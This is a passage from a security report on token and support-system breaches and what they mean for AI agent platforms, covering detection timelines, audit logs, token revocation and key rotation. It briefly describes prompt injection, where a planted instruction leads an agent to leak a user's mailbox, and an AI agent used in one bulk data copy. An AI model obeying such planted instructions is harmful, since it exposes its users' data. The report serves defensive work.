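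The benchmark rate affects how many of those people suffer a loss, and the agents' scopes affect how much each can lose. An agent that can only read a calendar and show the results to its owner has little to leak and no obvious way to leak it. An agent with access to a whole mailbox and a company file store, and permission to send messages, can leak years of correspondence after following one planted instruction. Prompt injection reaches one user at a time but doesn't require a break-in, while a thief who breaks into the platform's token store could reach every user at once, including those whose agents never read a hostile message.

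## How the breaches were detected and how long it took

How much an intruder can take from a token store or a support system depends partly on how soon someone notices. The table compares seven breached companies. "First warning" is the day the company first noticed something suspicious or heard about it from someone else, whether or not it understood the cause. "Containment" is the day the company closed the route the intruder had been using.

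The numbers in brackets are days since the first known access. For Storm-0558, May 15 to June 16 is 32 days.

| Breach | First known access | First warning | Who gave it | Containment | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Storm-0558) | 15 May 2023 | 16 June (32) | State Department, a customer | 24 June (40) | 11 July (57) |
| Okta | 28 September 2023 | 29 September (1) | 1Password, a customer | 17 October (19) for the service account; 19 October (21) for the last stolen tokens | 20 October (22) |
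| Salesloft Drift | 22 March 2025 | By 20 August (151) | Salesforce or Salesloft | 20 August (151) for Salesforce tokens; 5 September (167) for Drift as a whole | 20 August (151) |
| Context.ai | Unknown | March 2026, day unknown | Context.ai | March 2026, day unknown, for its servers; unknown for the stolen tokens | 19 April 2026 |
| Vercel | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 19 April 2026 |
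| Klue | 11 June 2026 | 12 June (1) | Salesforce | 12 June (1) | By 17 June (6) |
| WorkOS | 25 October 2026 | 30 October (5) | A WorkOS employee | 30 October (5) | 2 November (8) |

The count starts at the first access that investigators could date, which may be long after the theft that made it possible. Nobody has published when intruders stole Microsoft's key, Okta's service-account password or Klue's GitHub token. One date for Storm-0558 is also puzzling, because the Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June but discovered on 26 June that the group was using it.

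Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives 22 March 2025 as the start of the Drift intrusion. The attackers began taking data from customers' Salesforce accounts on 8 August. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, dates Salesloft's first notice to 20 August, so the first warning came within 12 days of the start of the thefts. Salesloft announced in that notice that it had detected a problem that day, but Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) credits Salesforce's own security teams with detecting the activity. Neither company has published the date of its first sign of trouble.

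Accounts also differ on who detected the Klue breach. FINRA wrote that Klue detected it, and Datadog wrote that Klue noticed unusual network connections. In its later summary of the investigation, Klue reported that Salesforce alerted it to the suspicious traffic. This version is the most convincing, because Klue had little reason to give Salesforce undeserved credit, and Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) agrees with it. Klue told its customers on 12 June according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms Impacted by Klue Supply Chain Attack*, or on 13 June according to Datadog. The table uses 17 June, the date of Salesforce's public advisory.

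The largest gaps in the public record concern the breaches closest to an AI agent platform. Context.ai's *Security Update*, which NHI Management Group dates to 19 April 2026, does not give the day of the intrusion that the company stopped in March. Vercel has not published when the attacker first got in or how it discovered the breach. If the customer's key that OpenAI reported as leaked on 10 April came from the Vercel breach, it was stolen at least nine days before Vercel's notice.

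### From a warning to the right explanation

1Password warned Okta one day after the intruder's first known access, but Okta did not disable the service account until 18 days after the warning. According to Bradbury, Okta's security team began investigating on the day of the warning but thought the most likely cause was malware or phishing at 1Password. The two companies met every day from 29 September to 2 October. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach* reports that 1Password was assured that Okta had not been breached, so it focused on its own employee who had uploaded the support file.

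BeyondTrust had stronger evidence. On 2 October its security team caught someone using an engineer's Okta session to try to create a powerful administrator account. At Okta's request, a BeyondTrust administrator had sent it a file containing that session half an hour earlier. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reports that BeyondTrust told Okta the next day that it was fairly confident Okta had suffered an intrusion, and repeated this on 11 and 13 October. Okta initially believed the alert did not result from a breach of its own systems.

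Microsoft made a similar assumption after the State Department's call, and first looked for malware on officials' devices. Okta and Microsoft both started with the explanation that is usually right, since a stolen laptop or password is far more common than a breach at the identity provider. But Okta should have considered its explanation much less likely after a second customer's report. Two security companies could have had unrelated infections within days of each other, but both had also just sent files to Okta's support desk.

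Victims also lost time because of the wrong explanation. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) spent its first two days collecting victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, to look for stolen tokens. The US State Department had found six compromised accounts by 19 June. Storm-0558 opened six more between 21 and 24 June, while Microsoft was investigating, so about half of the department's known compromised accounts were opened after it had reported the breach.

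Context.ai detected the intrusion itself but missed part of the damage. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike and informed one customer it had identified as affected. It did not learn until April, from information Vercel supplied and further work of its own, that the attacker had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Even if Context.ai stopped the intrusion as late as March 31, it took 19 days to learn of the probable token theft.

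Klue and WorkOS acted on the day they were warned. Salesforce could tell Klue which integration the suspicious traffic came from, and WorkOS's staff could trace the requests to a single tool. The State Department and 1Password could report only what had happened in their own accounts, so their providers had to work out which of the providers' systems was responsible. BeyondTrust's most useful contribution to the Okta investigation was therefore an IP address the intruder had used, which it supplied on 13 October. Okta found the service account three days later.

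### The log that Okta did not search

Okta's logs already contained evidence of the intruder's downloads, but its investigators missed it for 14 days because they started from the support cases and examined the log entries linked to them. The support system recorded one type of event when someone opened a file from within a case, and a different type, with a different record number, when someone went directly to the list of files, as the intruder did.

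Searching by the address from BeyondTrust solved this because such a search finds every type of event. But on 18 October, the day after it disabled the service account, Okta found that its copy of the logs lacked the final hours of the intruder's access. It searched again and found more downloaded files, and on 19 October it revoked the session tokens in them.

Cloudflare found the intruder in its own systems on 18 October, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Bradbury does not say whether Cloudflare's token was in one of the files that Okta found late, but the dates are consistent with that.

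Investigators can guard against this kind of mistake by performing the suspicious action themselves and checking which log entries appear. CISA did this during the Storm-0558 investigation. It could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it generated ordinary tokens and used them to copy email through the same interface the group had used. This showed CISA which record the group must have left. If Okta's staff had opened a test file by each available route, they would probably have found the second type of event.

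### The mailbox log behind the State Department's alert

The record CISA identified was MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to Exchange Online mailboxes. In 2023 Microsoft provided it only with a premium service, which the State Department had bought as part of its G5 licence. The department's analysts used the log to list every application that read its mail and learn how each one normally behaved. They then wrote alert rules for departures from that behaviour, including one they called Big Yellow Taxi.

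On 15 June 2023 the analysts noticed anomalies in access to the department's mail, and the next day the Big Yellow Taxi rule raised several alerts. The rule had given false alarms before, and these alerts could also have reflected normal activity. The department rated them as moderate but investigated, and contacted Microsoft the same day. It later told the FBI that the intruder had been in its mailboxes since 13 June. If so, the department noticed the intrusion within about two days. By then the group had been reading other victims' mail for a month.

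Organisations that bought the log also had to analyse it to detect an intrusion. The Board heard that few organisations analysed its many entries in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department drew on three years' experience of strange mailbox access when it wrote its detection rules. But few if any of the other victims had the log at all.

Microsoft turned the log on for victims once it had identified them, but it had not collected past entries for customers without the premium licence. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the theft of its data took place on 21 June, but audit logs later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Commerce also asked for Microsoft's internal records, which customers could not see, but received only part of them, which prevented a complete assessment. UK victims lacked the log too, so the NCSC could not verify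 what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

The Board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging by default, at no extra charge. It also found that Microsoft could probably have detected the intrusion without any customer's help, by looking for tokens that did not match how its own systems generate tokens.

### What short log retention hides

The Board heard that Storm-0558 may have entered mailboxes before 15 May, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days. Thirty days before the State Department's call is 17 May, so the published start of the intrusion is within two days of when the records would normally have begun. The 32 days in the table are therefore a minimum.

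Log retention also makes the rows hard to compare, because a company that keeps its logs longer can appear slower to detect a breach. Investigators traced the Drift intruders back to March 2025 because records from March still existed. If Salesloft had kept only 30 days of logs, the intrusion would appear to have begun in late July, and the detection delay would look like about 30 days instead of 151.

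Microsoft suspects that the group copied the signing key during its 2021 intrusion into the company's network, but has no log showing this. If Microsoft is right, the theft went unnoticed for about 22 to 26 months. The date and method will probably remain unknown unless investigators find another kind of evidence.

Intruders may also try to destroy records. After copying Cloudflare's support cases from Salesforce, the Drift attackers deleted the export job they had used. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs, and Larsen and colleagues found that the deletions had not affected Salesforce's logs for other victims. The stolen token let the attackers delete a job they had created, but gave them no control over Salesforce's event records.

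### The days before a bulk copy

Cloudflare's timeline shows how quickly attackers can steal data in bulk. The attackers entered its Salesforce account late on 12 August 2025. Over the next four days they listed the types of records it held, counted customers and users, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. A broad query on 13 August returned some support cases. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes.

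The WorkOS breach followed a similar sequence, with five days between the AI agent's first visit to the sales tool and the bulk copy. No alert went off, and according to WorkOS, the copying had finished by the time an employee noticed the heavy use.

An alarm triggered only by large exports would have been too late in both cases unless it also stopped the export. An alarm during the earlier exploration would have left four or five days to act. Even detection within a day can be too slow. Salesforce alerted Klue the day after the first malicious activity, but more than a dozen companies still lost data. The Drift tokens were revoked on 20 August, two days after the known thefts from Salesforce accounts ended.

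### Who noticed first

Customers noticed the Storm-0558 and Okta breaches before the providers did, but the other five breaches offer little evidence of that pattern. Salesforce, which is not a Klue customer, gave the first warning of the Klue breach and may have done the same for Drift. Context.ai and WorkOS noticed their own intrusions, and nobody has said who first noticed the one at Vercel.

In the breaches in the table, people usually noticed stolen access where someone used it. The State Department saw strange activity in its mailboxes, BeyondTrust in its Okta account and Salesforce in its customers' records. Even at WorkOS, the employee noticed the load on a connected system, not the requests arriving at the exposed tool. Context.ai is the exception because it found the intruder on its own servers, but it learned about the stolen tokens only after someone had used one at Vercel.

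Most customers did not detect the breaches themselves. In the Storm-0558 case, the State Department alerted Microsoft, which then identified the other 21 affected organisations. Cloudflare detected the Okta intruder in 2023, but in 2025 it did not notice the Drift attackers in its Salesforce account until Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, 11 days after the attackers first logged in. The business software company Workday (2025) also learned of the breach that day. The customers that did give early warnings were the State Department and several security companies, which are much better equipped to detect a breach than a typical user of an AI agent.

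The table also leaves out breaches that nobody has detected, which would have the longest delays. Storm-0558 might be missing too if the State Department had not bought the log or had ignored a moderate alert. The table probably overrepresents attackers who copy data in bulk, because they are easier to notice than those who read a few messages a week.

The table may also understate how often providers notice breaches first, because a provider that stops an intruder before any customer is harmed has less reason to publish a timeline. For example, the public learned that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity only because Cathedral publicised its test. Seven cases with such gaps cannot show which kind of company usually detects breaches first.

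### Telling a thief from an agent

Many of the usual warning signs mean little on an agent platform. Ana's agent may read 300 messages at three in the morning because she asked it to prepare her tax return, and it may use the same kind of Python software as the Drift and Klue attackers. Alerts based on speed, volume and time of day will therefore produce many false alarms, and if analysts raise the thresholds to reduce these, they will miss thefts.

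A request's source IP address is a better signal. Salesloft told companies whose software connects to Drift that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published set of addresses, and that they should treat any other successful connection as suspect. The same check would have worked for Klue, because the attacker there queried Salesforce from outside addresses. The list has to be exact, because the Drift attackers used one address belonging to AWS, which also hosted Drift.

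An agent platform can offer the same check if its connectors use a small, fixed set of addresses. This is harder for agents that browse websites or run on a user's computer. The check also fails if an intruder sends requests from inside the platform, so the address should not be the only test.

A request with no matching task would be stronger evidence. When Ana's agent searches her mail, the platform should have a record of her instruction and each connector request that followed. A thief using a copied token creates entries at the mail provider but none at the platform. If every genuine request carried an identifier that both companies recorded, they could compare logs to find requests the platform didn't make, much as an organisation can find forged SAML logins. An intruder who controls the connector software could still create false records, but would have to do more than copy a token.

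Patterns across many users can also reveal a thief. A search for the word "password" in Ana's mailbox might be a reasonable request from Ana, but the same search in 5,000 mailboxes within an hour is probably theft. Only the platform and the mail provider can see this pattern, since each user sees only their own account. The platform can judge it better because it knows which scheduled features, such as a morning summary, make thousands of agents do similar work at once.

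Early exploration is a weaker sign of a breach on an agent platform than it was at Cloudflare, because an agent that has just gained access to a file store may sensibly begin by listing its folders. Datadog's other indicators, such as bursts of failed requests and unfamiliar client software, have the same weakness, because agents try things that do not work and their developers change the software often. Datadog has less confidence in client program names as evidence than in addresses. These signs are most useful in combination, for example when an unfamiliar address makes a series of failed requests for many users.

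None of this would reveal a successful prompt injection, because a misled agent makes its requests as part of a real task. To find the cause, an investigator needs to know which documents the model read before it acted, and whether the action fits what the user asked for. In the supplier example, the record would show that the agent opened the proposal just before its unexplained search.

### The logs that agents would need

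A request from an agent platform to a mail provider never passes through the network of the user's employer. Cloudflare says that records of traffic between two outside companies can be hard to capture but are essential for a security team. The employer depends on one of the two companies to supply them.

The mail provider's log should record the message or file that the agent opened, the application, the address the request came from and the time. An employer could then compare each application with its normal behaviour, as the State Department did. The log should be part of the ordinary service, since victims who start paying for it after a breach cannot recover the earlier records. Thirty days of records would be too few, because the Drift intruders were inside for 139 days before they began taking customers' Salesforce data.

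Someone like Ana will not write alert rules. A plain list of what her agent read, sent or changed, with a way to report entries she doesn't recognise, would serve her better. This would catch only thefts made through the platform, for example by someone who had stolen her login session. If a thief used a copied token directly at the mail provider, the theft would not appear on the platform's list, so the mail provider needs to offer her a list as well.

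In return, outside services need the platform's current addresses, an identifier for each agent or task, and a security contact who will answer at any hour. Salesforce's warning was so useful to Klue because Klue acted on it the same morning.

The platform also needs its own log of which program read each stored credential, when, and for which task. Vercel kept such a log for its customers' environment variables, and found additional compromised accounts by searching it when it widened its investigation in April 2026. An agent platform with an equivalent log could list the users whose tokens an intruder had read. The platform would have to store the log where the intruder could not alter it, and keep the tokens out of the log.

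## Cutting off access after a breach

Once a company finds out what an intruder took, it has to cut off the stolen access. A single login leaves traces in several systems, and one of them may still accept the intruder after the others have stopped. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) describes incidents in which a company cancelled an account, key or token, but the intruder could still get in through another system. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the US guidance finalized in September 2026 covers revoking tokens as well as issuing and checking them.

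### What revocation has to reach

Suppose a thief steals an identity provider's signing key and uses it to enter the expense system and the mailbox of Ana, the employee from the earlier examples. The companies involved then have six things to deal with:

1. **The signing key.** The provider stops using the key and removes the matching public key from its published list. This blocks new forgeries only at services that read the updated list.
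2. **Cached copies of the public key.** A service that stored the old list will keep accepting forgeries until it fetches the new one. Microsoft advises services to refresh their copies at least once a day, according to Wiz, so even a careful service may be a day behind.
3. **Open sessions.** The expense system checked the forged token once and then gave the thief's browser its own cookie. It has no reason to look at the key again, so it has to end the session itself.
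4. **Access tokens.** The thief may have used the forged login to obtain ordinary access tokens for the mailbox. A different, sound key may have signed these, in which case removing the stolen key doesn't affect them.
5. **Refresh tokens.** The service that issued them has to cancel them.
6. **Copied secrets.** Passwords and API keys found in Ana's mail belong to other services, and someone has to replace each one there.

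Disabling Ana's account at the identity provider stops new logins. It does not by itself close the expense system's session, and it has no effect on a refresh token that a separate file-storage company issued to her agent. An intruder may also have used an open session to set up other ways in. Wiz warned that Storm-0558 could have issued itself access keys inside an application, or installed a backdoor, before Microsoft cancelled the stolen key.

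The order of the work also matters. At Klue, the attacker's code collected credentials inside the program that used them, so it would also have collected the replacements if Klue had issued them before removing the code.

### Microsoft's clean-up after Storm-0558

Microsoft had to cut off Storm-0558 in stages. The first date in the table comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board and the others from Microsoft.

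| Date in 2023 | What Microsoft did | What this was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Invalidated the stolen key | Signing new tokens |
| 26 June | Stopped its mail service from renewing tokens that the service had itself issued | Renewing access without the key |
| 27 June | Blocked tokens signed with the key in the browser version of its mail service | Reading work mail with forged tokens |
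| 29 June | Finished replacing the key and revoked every other consumer signing key then in use | Using any other consumer key the group might have |
| 3 July | Blocked the key for all affected personal accounts | Using tokens made earlier |

Cancelling the key was not enough, because Storm-0558 already held genuine Exchange tokens that it could renew without the key. The 26 June step stopped those renewals. Microsoft also cleared cached data in the systems behind its mail service, to invalidate credentials derived from the key, and fixed the check that had let a consumer key open work mailboxes.

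Microsoft replaced some keys without evidence that anyone had stolen them. The Board reports that Microsoft issued new signing keys for both personal and work accounts from systems it considered safer. This was a sensible precaution because Microsoft didn't know how the group had obtained one key, so it couldn't rule out that the group had others.

The Board puts the key's invalidation on 24 June, but Wiz examined an archived copy of Microsoft's public key list from 27 June that still included the key. Perhaps Microsoft blocked the key inside its own systems first, in which case other companies' applications would have kept accepting it for at least three more days. The Board's date is 40 days after the first known access, but the clean-up for personal accounts finished only on 3 July, 49 days after that access.

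The group kept trying during the clean-up. According to Microsoft's list, four of the servers it used to replay tokens first appeared on 28 and 29 June, after the block on work mail. The last went offline on 4 July, a day after the final step. The group may still have had working tokens for some personal accounts until then, but Microsoft doesn't report that it did.

Microsoft ran both the identity provider and the mail service, so its mail customers didn't have to do anything. It could not clear the key from the caches of other companies' applications, so the owners of those applications had to do that.

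Some victims had reasons not to cut off all access at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to weigh disabling the compromised systems against leaving them running to study the intrusion and confirm that the group couldn't get back in. The US Commerce Department temporarily stopped using the affected mailboxes.

### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

A few missed credentials can be enough for an intruder, as Cloudflare found after the 2023 Okta breach. The breach exposed thousands of its credentials, and Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed four, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas). An intruder began testing those four on 14 November, 27 days after the date Cloudflare gives for the Okta compromise.

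One of the four credentials was a token that gave remote access to the Atlassian software Cloudflare used for its internal wiki, bug reports and source code. Another was a service account with administrative rights over the bug reports. The third gave access to the source code, and the fourth gave access to an AWS environment that held no customer data.

The intruder couldn't get into Cloudflare's Okta account or customer dashboard, but the Atlassian credentials worked. By 22 November the intruder had opened 202 wiki pages and 36 bug reports, including some about replacing secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. The intruder then viewed 120 code repositories and prepared 76 of them for download. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies had left its systems, so it assumed they had.

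The intruder had also prepared for losing the stolen account. On 16 November they used it to create another that looked like an ordinary employee's, and on 22 November they installed a remote-control program on the Atlassian server. The removal on 23 and 24 November went as follows, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November, 16:00 | An automated alert reports a suspicious change to the stolen service account |
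| 16:35 | Cloudflare disables that account |
| 17:23 | Cloudflare finds and disables the account the intruder created |
| 21:31 | Cloudflare blocks the intruder's known network addresses |
| 24 November, 10:44 | The intruder's last known activity |
| 11:59 | Cloudflare removes the remote-control program |

The intruder was still active about 18 hours after Cloudflare disabled the stolen account. If Cloudflare had done nothing more, the intruder could have continued through the other account or the program on the server.

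Cloudflare replaced all of its production credentials, more than 5,000, only after this intrusion. It also examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. The immediate effort lasted until 5 January 2024. Prince and colleagues report no effect on customer data or systems, and the security firm CrowdStrike found nothing that Cloudflare's investigators had missed.

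Cloudflare had skipped the four credentials because staff mistakenly believed they were unused. That belief was a reason to cancel them first, because cancelling an unused credential breaks nothing, and if the credential is in use, the failure reveals a system that someone had forgotten. An agent platform will have many credentials that appear unused, including connections that users set up once and never opened again.

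### Leaked secrets that still work years later

Many companies never replace a secret after it leaks. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials, scans the code that developers publish on GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a January 2026 retest of secrets that the company had found and confirmed as working in 2022. Over 64% still worked, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier.

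The percentage covers only secrets that worked when GitGuardian first found them, not all leaked secrets. It also leaves out types of secret that GitGuardian can't test automatically, and the company doesn't give the sample size. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets are low-risk, such as those for test systems. Even with these limits, the result is hard to explain except as widespread neglect.

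GitGuardian also gives figures for secrets leaked in later years:

| Year of leak | Share still working |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Almost a quarter of the 2025 secrets no longer worked, and the share was only slightly higher in the older groups. Owners seem to either cancel a leaked secret fairly soon or leave it active for years.

Much of the delay in revoking leaked secrets comes from fear of breaking something. Developers copy a secret into build systems, settings and several code repositories, and nobody keeps a list of the copies. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), an article that promotes GitGuardian's products, describes security engineers who can see that a leaked secret works but can't tell which services would fail without it. It recommends issuing a replacement, moving every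 program to it, then revoking the old secret and confirming that it no longer works.

This order suits a leak that nobody seems to have exploited. During an active theft, it leaves the thief with access while the company updates its programs. It also doesn't suit an agent platform's refresh tokens, because the platform can't issue replacements. Ana has to approve a new connection, so her agent will lose access to her mailbox at least until she does.

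### How companies cancel tokens and pass on warnings

In OAuth, a company that holds a token can ask the service that issued it to revoke it by sending the token to the service's revocation endpoint. According to Identity Authority's *Token Revocation*, revoking a refresh token usually also revokes the access tokens obtained with it, but this depends on the service. A signed access token may still be accepted after it is revoked, until it expires, unless the service receiving it checks for revocation.

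Microsoft has partly closed this gap with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), which lets a service reject a token before it expires. By September 2026, Exchange, SharePoint and Teams supported it, but other parts of Microsoft 365 did not (Redmond, 2026, *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365*). Microsoft's *Instant revocation of service principal bearer tokens with CAE* (2026) explains how administrators can also revoke tokens that belong to applications rather than people before they expire. An agent that runs under its own identity in Entra ID would need this kind of revocation.

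The main standard for sharing security signals between companies is the Shared Signals Framework. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025, along with two companion standards that define the messages. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a session, and the other covers changes to a whole account, such as a suspected takeover.

Suppose Ana's employer learns that someone has stolen her session. Its identity provider, the transmitter, signs a short message that the session is no longer valid and sends it to the services subscribed to such warnings, the receivers. Each receiver checks the signature, finds Ana's account and decides how to respond. An agent platform that received the message could log her out and pause her agent.

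Companies have begun to adopt the standard, though most of the evidence comes from firms that sell identity or security products:

- In October 2025 companies tested the final versions with each other for the first time, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025).
- Palo Alto Networks' *Shared Signals Framework Transmitter for Okta* (2025) describes a connection through which a warning about a risky user can lead Okta to end all of that user's sessions and tokens.
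- Google began testing a receiver for Google Workspace in September 2025, in a closed trial, according to devicebase's *Available in closed beta* (2025).
- Tulshibagwale (2025), in *Why CAEP matters now*, lists Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta and SailPoint among the other adopters. He is the chief technology officer of SGNL, which sells products based on the standard.
- In April 2026 Britive (2026), which sells software for controlling powerful accounts, announced support that extends to AI agents' identities.

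The companies were still settling some details in late 2026. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026), a separate profile drafted in February, specifies what products must support to work together. On 15 September the working group agreed to revise it and start the review again, according to the OpenID Foundation.

None of these announcements describes a mail provider that cancels an agent platform's tokens when the platform reports a theft. The standard could transmit such a report, but the two companies would have to agree in advance how the mail provider would respond.

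### Cancelling 20 million tokens

An agent platform with 5 million users, each of whom has connected four services, holds 20 million refresh tokens. If the platform can cancel 500 a second, canceling them all takes about 11 hours. If it cancels them in random order, the average token stays usable for more than five hours after canceling begins.

The actual time depends on the slowest service. If one mail provider issued 5 million of the tokens and accepts only 50 cancellations a second, cancelling those tokens alone takes almost 28 hours. Some requests will also fail. At a 1% failure rate, the platform would have to retry 200,000 cancellations, and it needs a record of every result to know which ones.

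A platform can reduce the harm by revoking tokens in the right order. It should start with the tokens that the intruder read, according to its logs, then move to those with the broadest scopes. It could also ask the largest services to cancel all the tokens they have issued to it, which they can do in bulk because they keep their own records. The platform should arrange this procedure with each service in advance.

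The platform can also replace its application's secret at each service, which is faster because it takes one change per application rather than one per user. Many users wouldn't notice the change. The platform's refresh tokens normally work only together with this secret, so once a service rejects the old one, a thief who copied it along with the tokens can no longer obtain new access tokens there. This fails if the thief is still inside the platform and can copy the new secret. It also doesn't affect access tokens the thief already holds, some of which may be long-lived. The platform should therefore use it to limit the damage while it cancels the tokens themselves.

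Once the platform cancels the tokens, 5 million people have to reconnect their accounts, which means up to 20 million consent screens in total. Agents will stop partway through tasks, perhaps after booking a flight but before booking the hotel. Scheduled tasks will fail while their owners are asleep. Criminals can send convincing emails that ask people to reconnect their mailboxes, so the platform should ask users to reconnect inside its own application and tell them not to follow emailed links.

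Some users will never reconnect, but many of them will have already stopped using their agents and left a working token behind.

### Who may order the cut-off

Four parties can cut off an agent's access to a workplace mailbox. The employee can withdraw permission in the mail provider's settings, and the employer's administrator can block the application for all staff. The agent platform can cancel the tokens it holds, and the mail provider can cancel any token it has issued. Each party has different information about a breach. The platform may know that someone broke in while the mail provider sees only strange requests and the employee knows nothing.

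An employer's security team will often want to disconnect an agent from every outside service at once, but OAuth gives the team no general way to do so. A planned internet standard called Global Token Revocation would let an outside party, such as an identity provider, request this, but Identity Authority describes it as an unfinished draft.

Okta offers another approach called Cross App Access, which routes agents' connections to business software through the employer's own identity controls. By June 2026 more than 25 software makers had joined, including Slack, Atlassian and Anthropic (for its Claude assistant), according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This should make it easier for an employer to stop an agent's connections from one place. It doesn't help someone who has connected a personal mailbox, because no employer controls the connection between the agent and the mail provider.

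The power to order a cut-off also needs protection, because a forged order could disconnect millions of people. Shared Signals handles this reasonably well because the sender reports an event and the receiver acts on it according to its own rules. In the Palo Alto Networks example, the customer's Okta administrator decides in advance which warnings will end a user's sessions. A receiver could act immediately on a warning about one user but require a person to confirm a warning about a million users.

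Cancelling tokens is a difficult commercial decision for a platform because it can cause an outage, which is obvious at once, while a theft may go unnoticed. Microsoft faced the same problem when it stopped rotating its consumer keys. A platform can make the right decision more likely by giving a named security engineer on each shift the authority to cancel tokens without the product team's approval, and by practising on a small group of test accounts.

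## Design measures that limit the damage from one breach

Cancelling millions of stolen tokens takes hours, so a platform is better off if one break-in exposes fewer of them. After the Storm-0558 intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed all the major US cloud companies and recommended eight measures for identity systems, each already used by at least one of those companies.

The Board wrote for companies that issue tokens, while an agent platform mostly holds tokens that others issued. A measure that would have stopped Storm-0558 may therefore do nothing to protect the token to Ana's mailbox.

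### Telling forged tokens from real ones

In 2023 Exchange accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued. Stateful tokens prevent this. The provider records a unique identifier for every token in a database when it issues the token. A service that receives a token looks up the identifier and refuses the token if the database has no entry for it, even if the signature is valid.

Google rebuilt its identity system to use stateful tokens wherever possible after Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign in which hackers broke into Google and dozens of other companies. Google has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora. The Board found that the other major cloud companies had all worked to protect their identity systems against key theft, but Microsoft had not given enough priority to redesigning its older ones.

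Stateful tokens would have kept Storm-0558 out of Exchange even with the old key still valid and the issuer check still missing. However, they require a database lookup for every request, and if the database fails, nobody can get in. A service can cache a successful lookup for a minute to reduce the load, but a token revoked during that minute will keep working until the minute ends.

The Board notes that stateful checks can't cover third-party services that rely on a cloud provider for login, because those services have to trust the token's signature. Google shortened how long its remaining stateless tokens stay valid, which gives thieves less time to find a working key.

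An agent platform can use stateful tokens for its own login sessions and internal programs, but these don't protect the mailbox tokens it stores. If a thief copies Ana's token, the mail provider will still find it in its database, because the provider issued it.

Hidden markers are an easier way to spot forgeries. The provider adds a private detail to each token, such as an unusual value in a field that other companies ignore, and an alarm goes off when a token arrives without it. Storm-0558 signed tokens with its own software, so its first forgery would have set off the alarm if the group had missed such a marker. The Board describes markers as a "canary in the coal mine" and warns that an attacker may notice and reproduce them. A marker computed with a second secret key would be harder to reproduce than a fixed value.

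Markers can expose forged login sessions on an agent platform, but they can't expose a copied mailbox token, because the copy includes any marker the original had. The closest equivalent for stored tokens is a decoy. The platform creates dummy users, connects them to mailboxes that nobody uses, and asks the mail provider to report any access to those mailboxes. Suppose 20 of a platform's 20,000 stored tokens are decoys. A thief who tries 5% of the tokens at random has about a 64% chance of using at least one decoy, and a thief who tries them all is certain to. Decoys would work poorly against a group like Storm-0558, which chose mailboxes based on who owned them.

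The Board's third aid to detection is linkable tokens. A single login can lead to many tokens because services exchange one token for another. If the provider puts a shared identifier in all of them and in customers' logs, an investigator can trace everything that came from that login. Storm-0558 used its forged tokens to get ordinary Exchange tokens and then renewed those, but the logs available to customers did not show the connection. With linked tokens, the State Department could have traced the rest of the chain from one suspicious entry. It might also have noticed that the chain did not begin with a real login.

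Linking makes logs larger, and also more sensitive because the identifier connects each person's activity across services. On an agent platform, the linked records could run from Ana's instruction through every connector request, if the outside services also record the identifier.

### Replacing keys automatically

The Board suggests that providers replace signing keys often, for instance monthly, and automate and monitor the process. *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (Dhavase, 2025) adapts the Board's advice for ordinary companies and suggests weekly rotation. Under a monthly schedule, the key from 2016 would have stopped working almost seven years before Storm-0558 used it, and years before 2021, when Microsoft suspects the group copied it.

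The main objection to rotating keys is that it can lock people out, as Microsoft's manual process did in 2021. Automatic systems reduce this risk by letting old and new keys overlap. Duende Software's *Signing Key Management And Rotation In IdentityServer* describes the default schedule in a program companies use to run their own identity provider. The program publishes each new key 14 days before signing with it, replaces it after 90 days, and keeps the old key on the public list for another 14 days.

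A service that refreshes its copy of the list once a day therefore has each new key almost two weeks before needing it. Auth0's *Tenant Signing Key Rotation* describes a similar approach at another identity provider, which always publishes several keys to avoid application downtime.

The overlap slightly weakens security, because a thief can also use a retired key for its last 14 days on the list. An application whose developer copied one key into the code by hand will still fail at the next rotation. This is a reason to rotate often, since the failure then comes soon after the mistake, while the developer may still remember making it. After years without a rotation, a company can't predict how many applications will break and is more tempted to postpone.

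An agent platform can rotate the keys that sign its users' sessions in the same way. Rotating the keys that encrypt its stored tokens helps less after a theft, because the thief may have already decrypted the tokens, which will keep working until the outside services cancel them.

OAuth offers a closer equivalent for refresh tokens. The outside service that issued a refresh token can replace it each time the platform uses it and reject the old one. If a thief has used a copy, the platform will eventually present a token that the service has already replaced, and the service can then cancel the whole connection. The service decides whether to use this method. But if a network fault loses the reply containing the new token, the platform has only the old one, and Ana has to reconnect her mailbox.

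### Tokens that work only with a key

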